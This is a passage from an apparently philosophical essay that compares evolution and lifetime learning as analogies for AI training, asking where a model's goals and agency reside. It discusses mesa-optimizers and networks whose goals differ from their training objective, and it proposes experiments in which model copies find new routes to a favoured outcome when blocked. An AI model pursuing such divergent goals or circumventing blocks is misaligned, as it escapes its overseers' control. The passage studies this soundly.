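| What corresponds to the genome | The network's weights | The code, including the reward function |
| What corresponds to evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| What corresponds to a lifetime of learning | Learning and reasoning within a task | Training |
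| What the gap between fitness and human wants warns of | A network whose goals differ from its training objective | A reward function that fails to capture what engineers want |
| Where agency would lie | In the network's activity during a task | In the trained network, across tasks |

If training is like evolution, the weights are like a genome that shapes how the model learns. Each conversation or task would be a short life that starts from the same genome, and an agent might exist only for that long. Two copies of a model could then pursue opposing goals because they had been given different prompts.

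If training is like a lifetime of learning, the trained network is like an adult who brings established goals to every new task. All copies would start with the same goals. If the weights kept changing during use, as Byrnes expects for AGI, the process that changes them would be part of the agent, just as learning is part of a person and keeps developing their goals.

The goal doesn't belong to the training procedure on either mapping, because gradient descent, like the dopamine rule, can change a system without representing what the system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for the network as a whole, so a mesa-optimizer doesn't have to be a separate agent hidden in the network.

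*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", because natural selection has not shaped it to survive, grow and reproduce. This difference from animals counts against AI agency on accounts that require an agent to keep itself going. But people also acquire most of their particular goals through learning, so being acquired doesn't show that a preference belongs to someone else.

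Experiments could help show which mapping describes a given system better. Researchers could give copies of one network many unrelated tasks and block the usual route to an outcome the network seems to favour. If copies keep finding new ways to reach the same outcome, even when their prompts give them no reason to, the goal probably belongs to the trained network. If they pursue it only after certain prompts, it more likely formed during the task. A single system could have both kinds of goal, as a person can have lasting ambitions and also want to win a game they have just learned.
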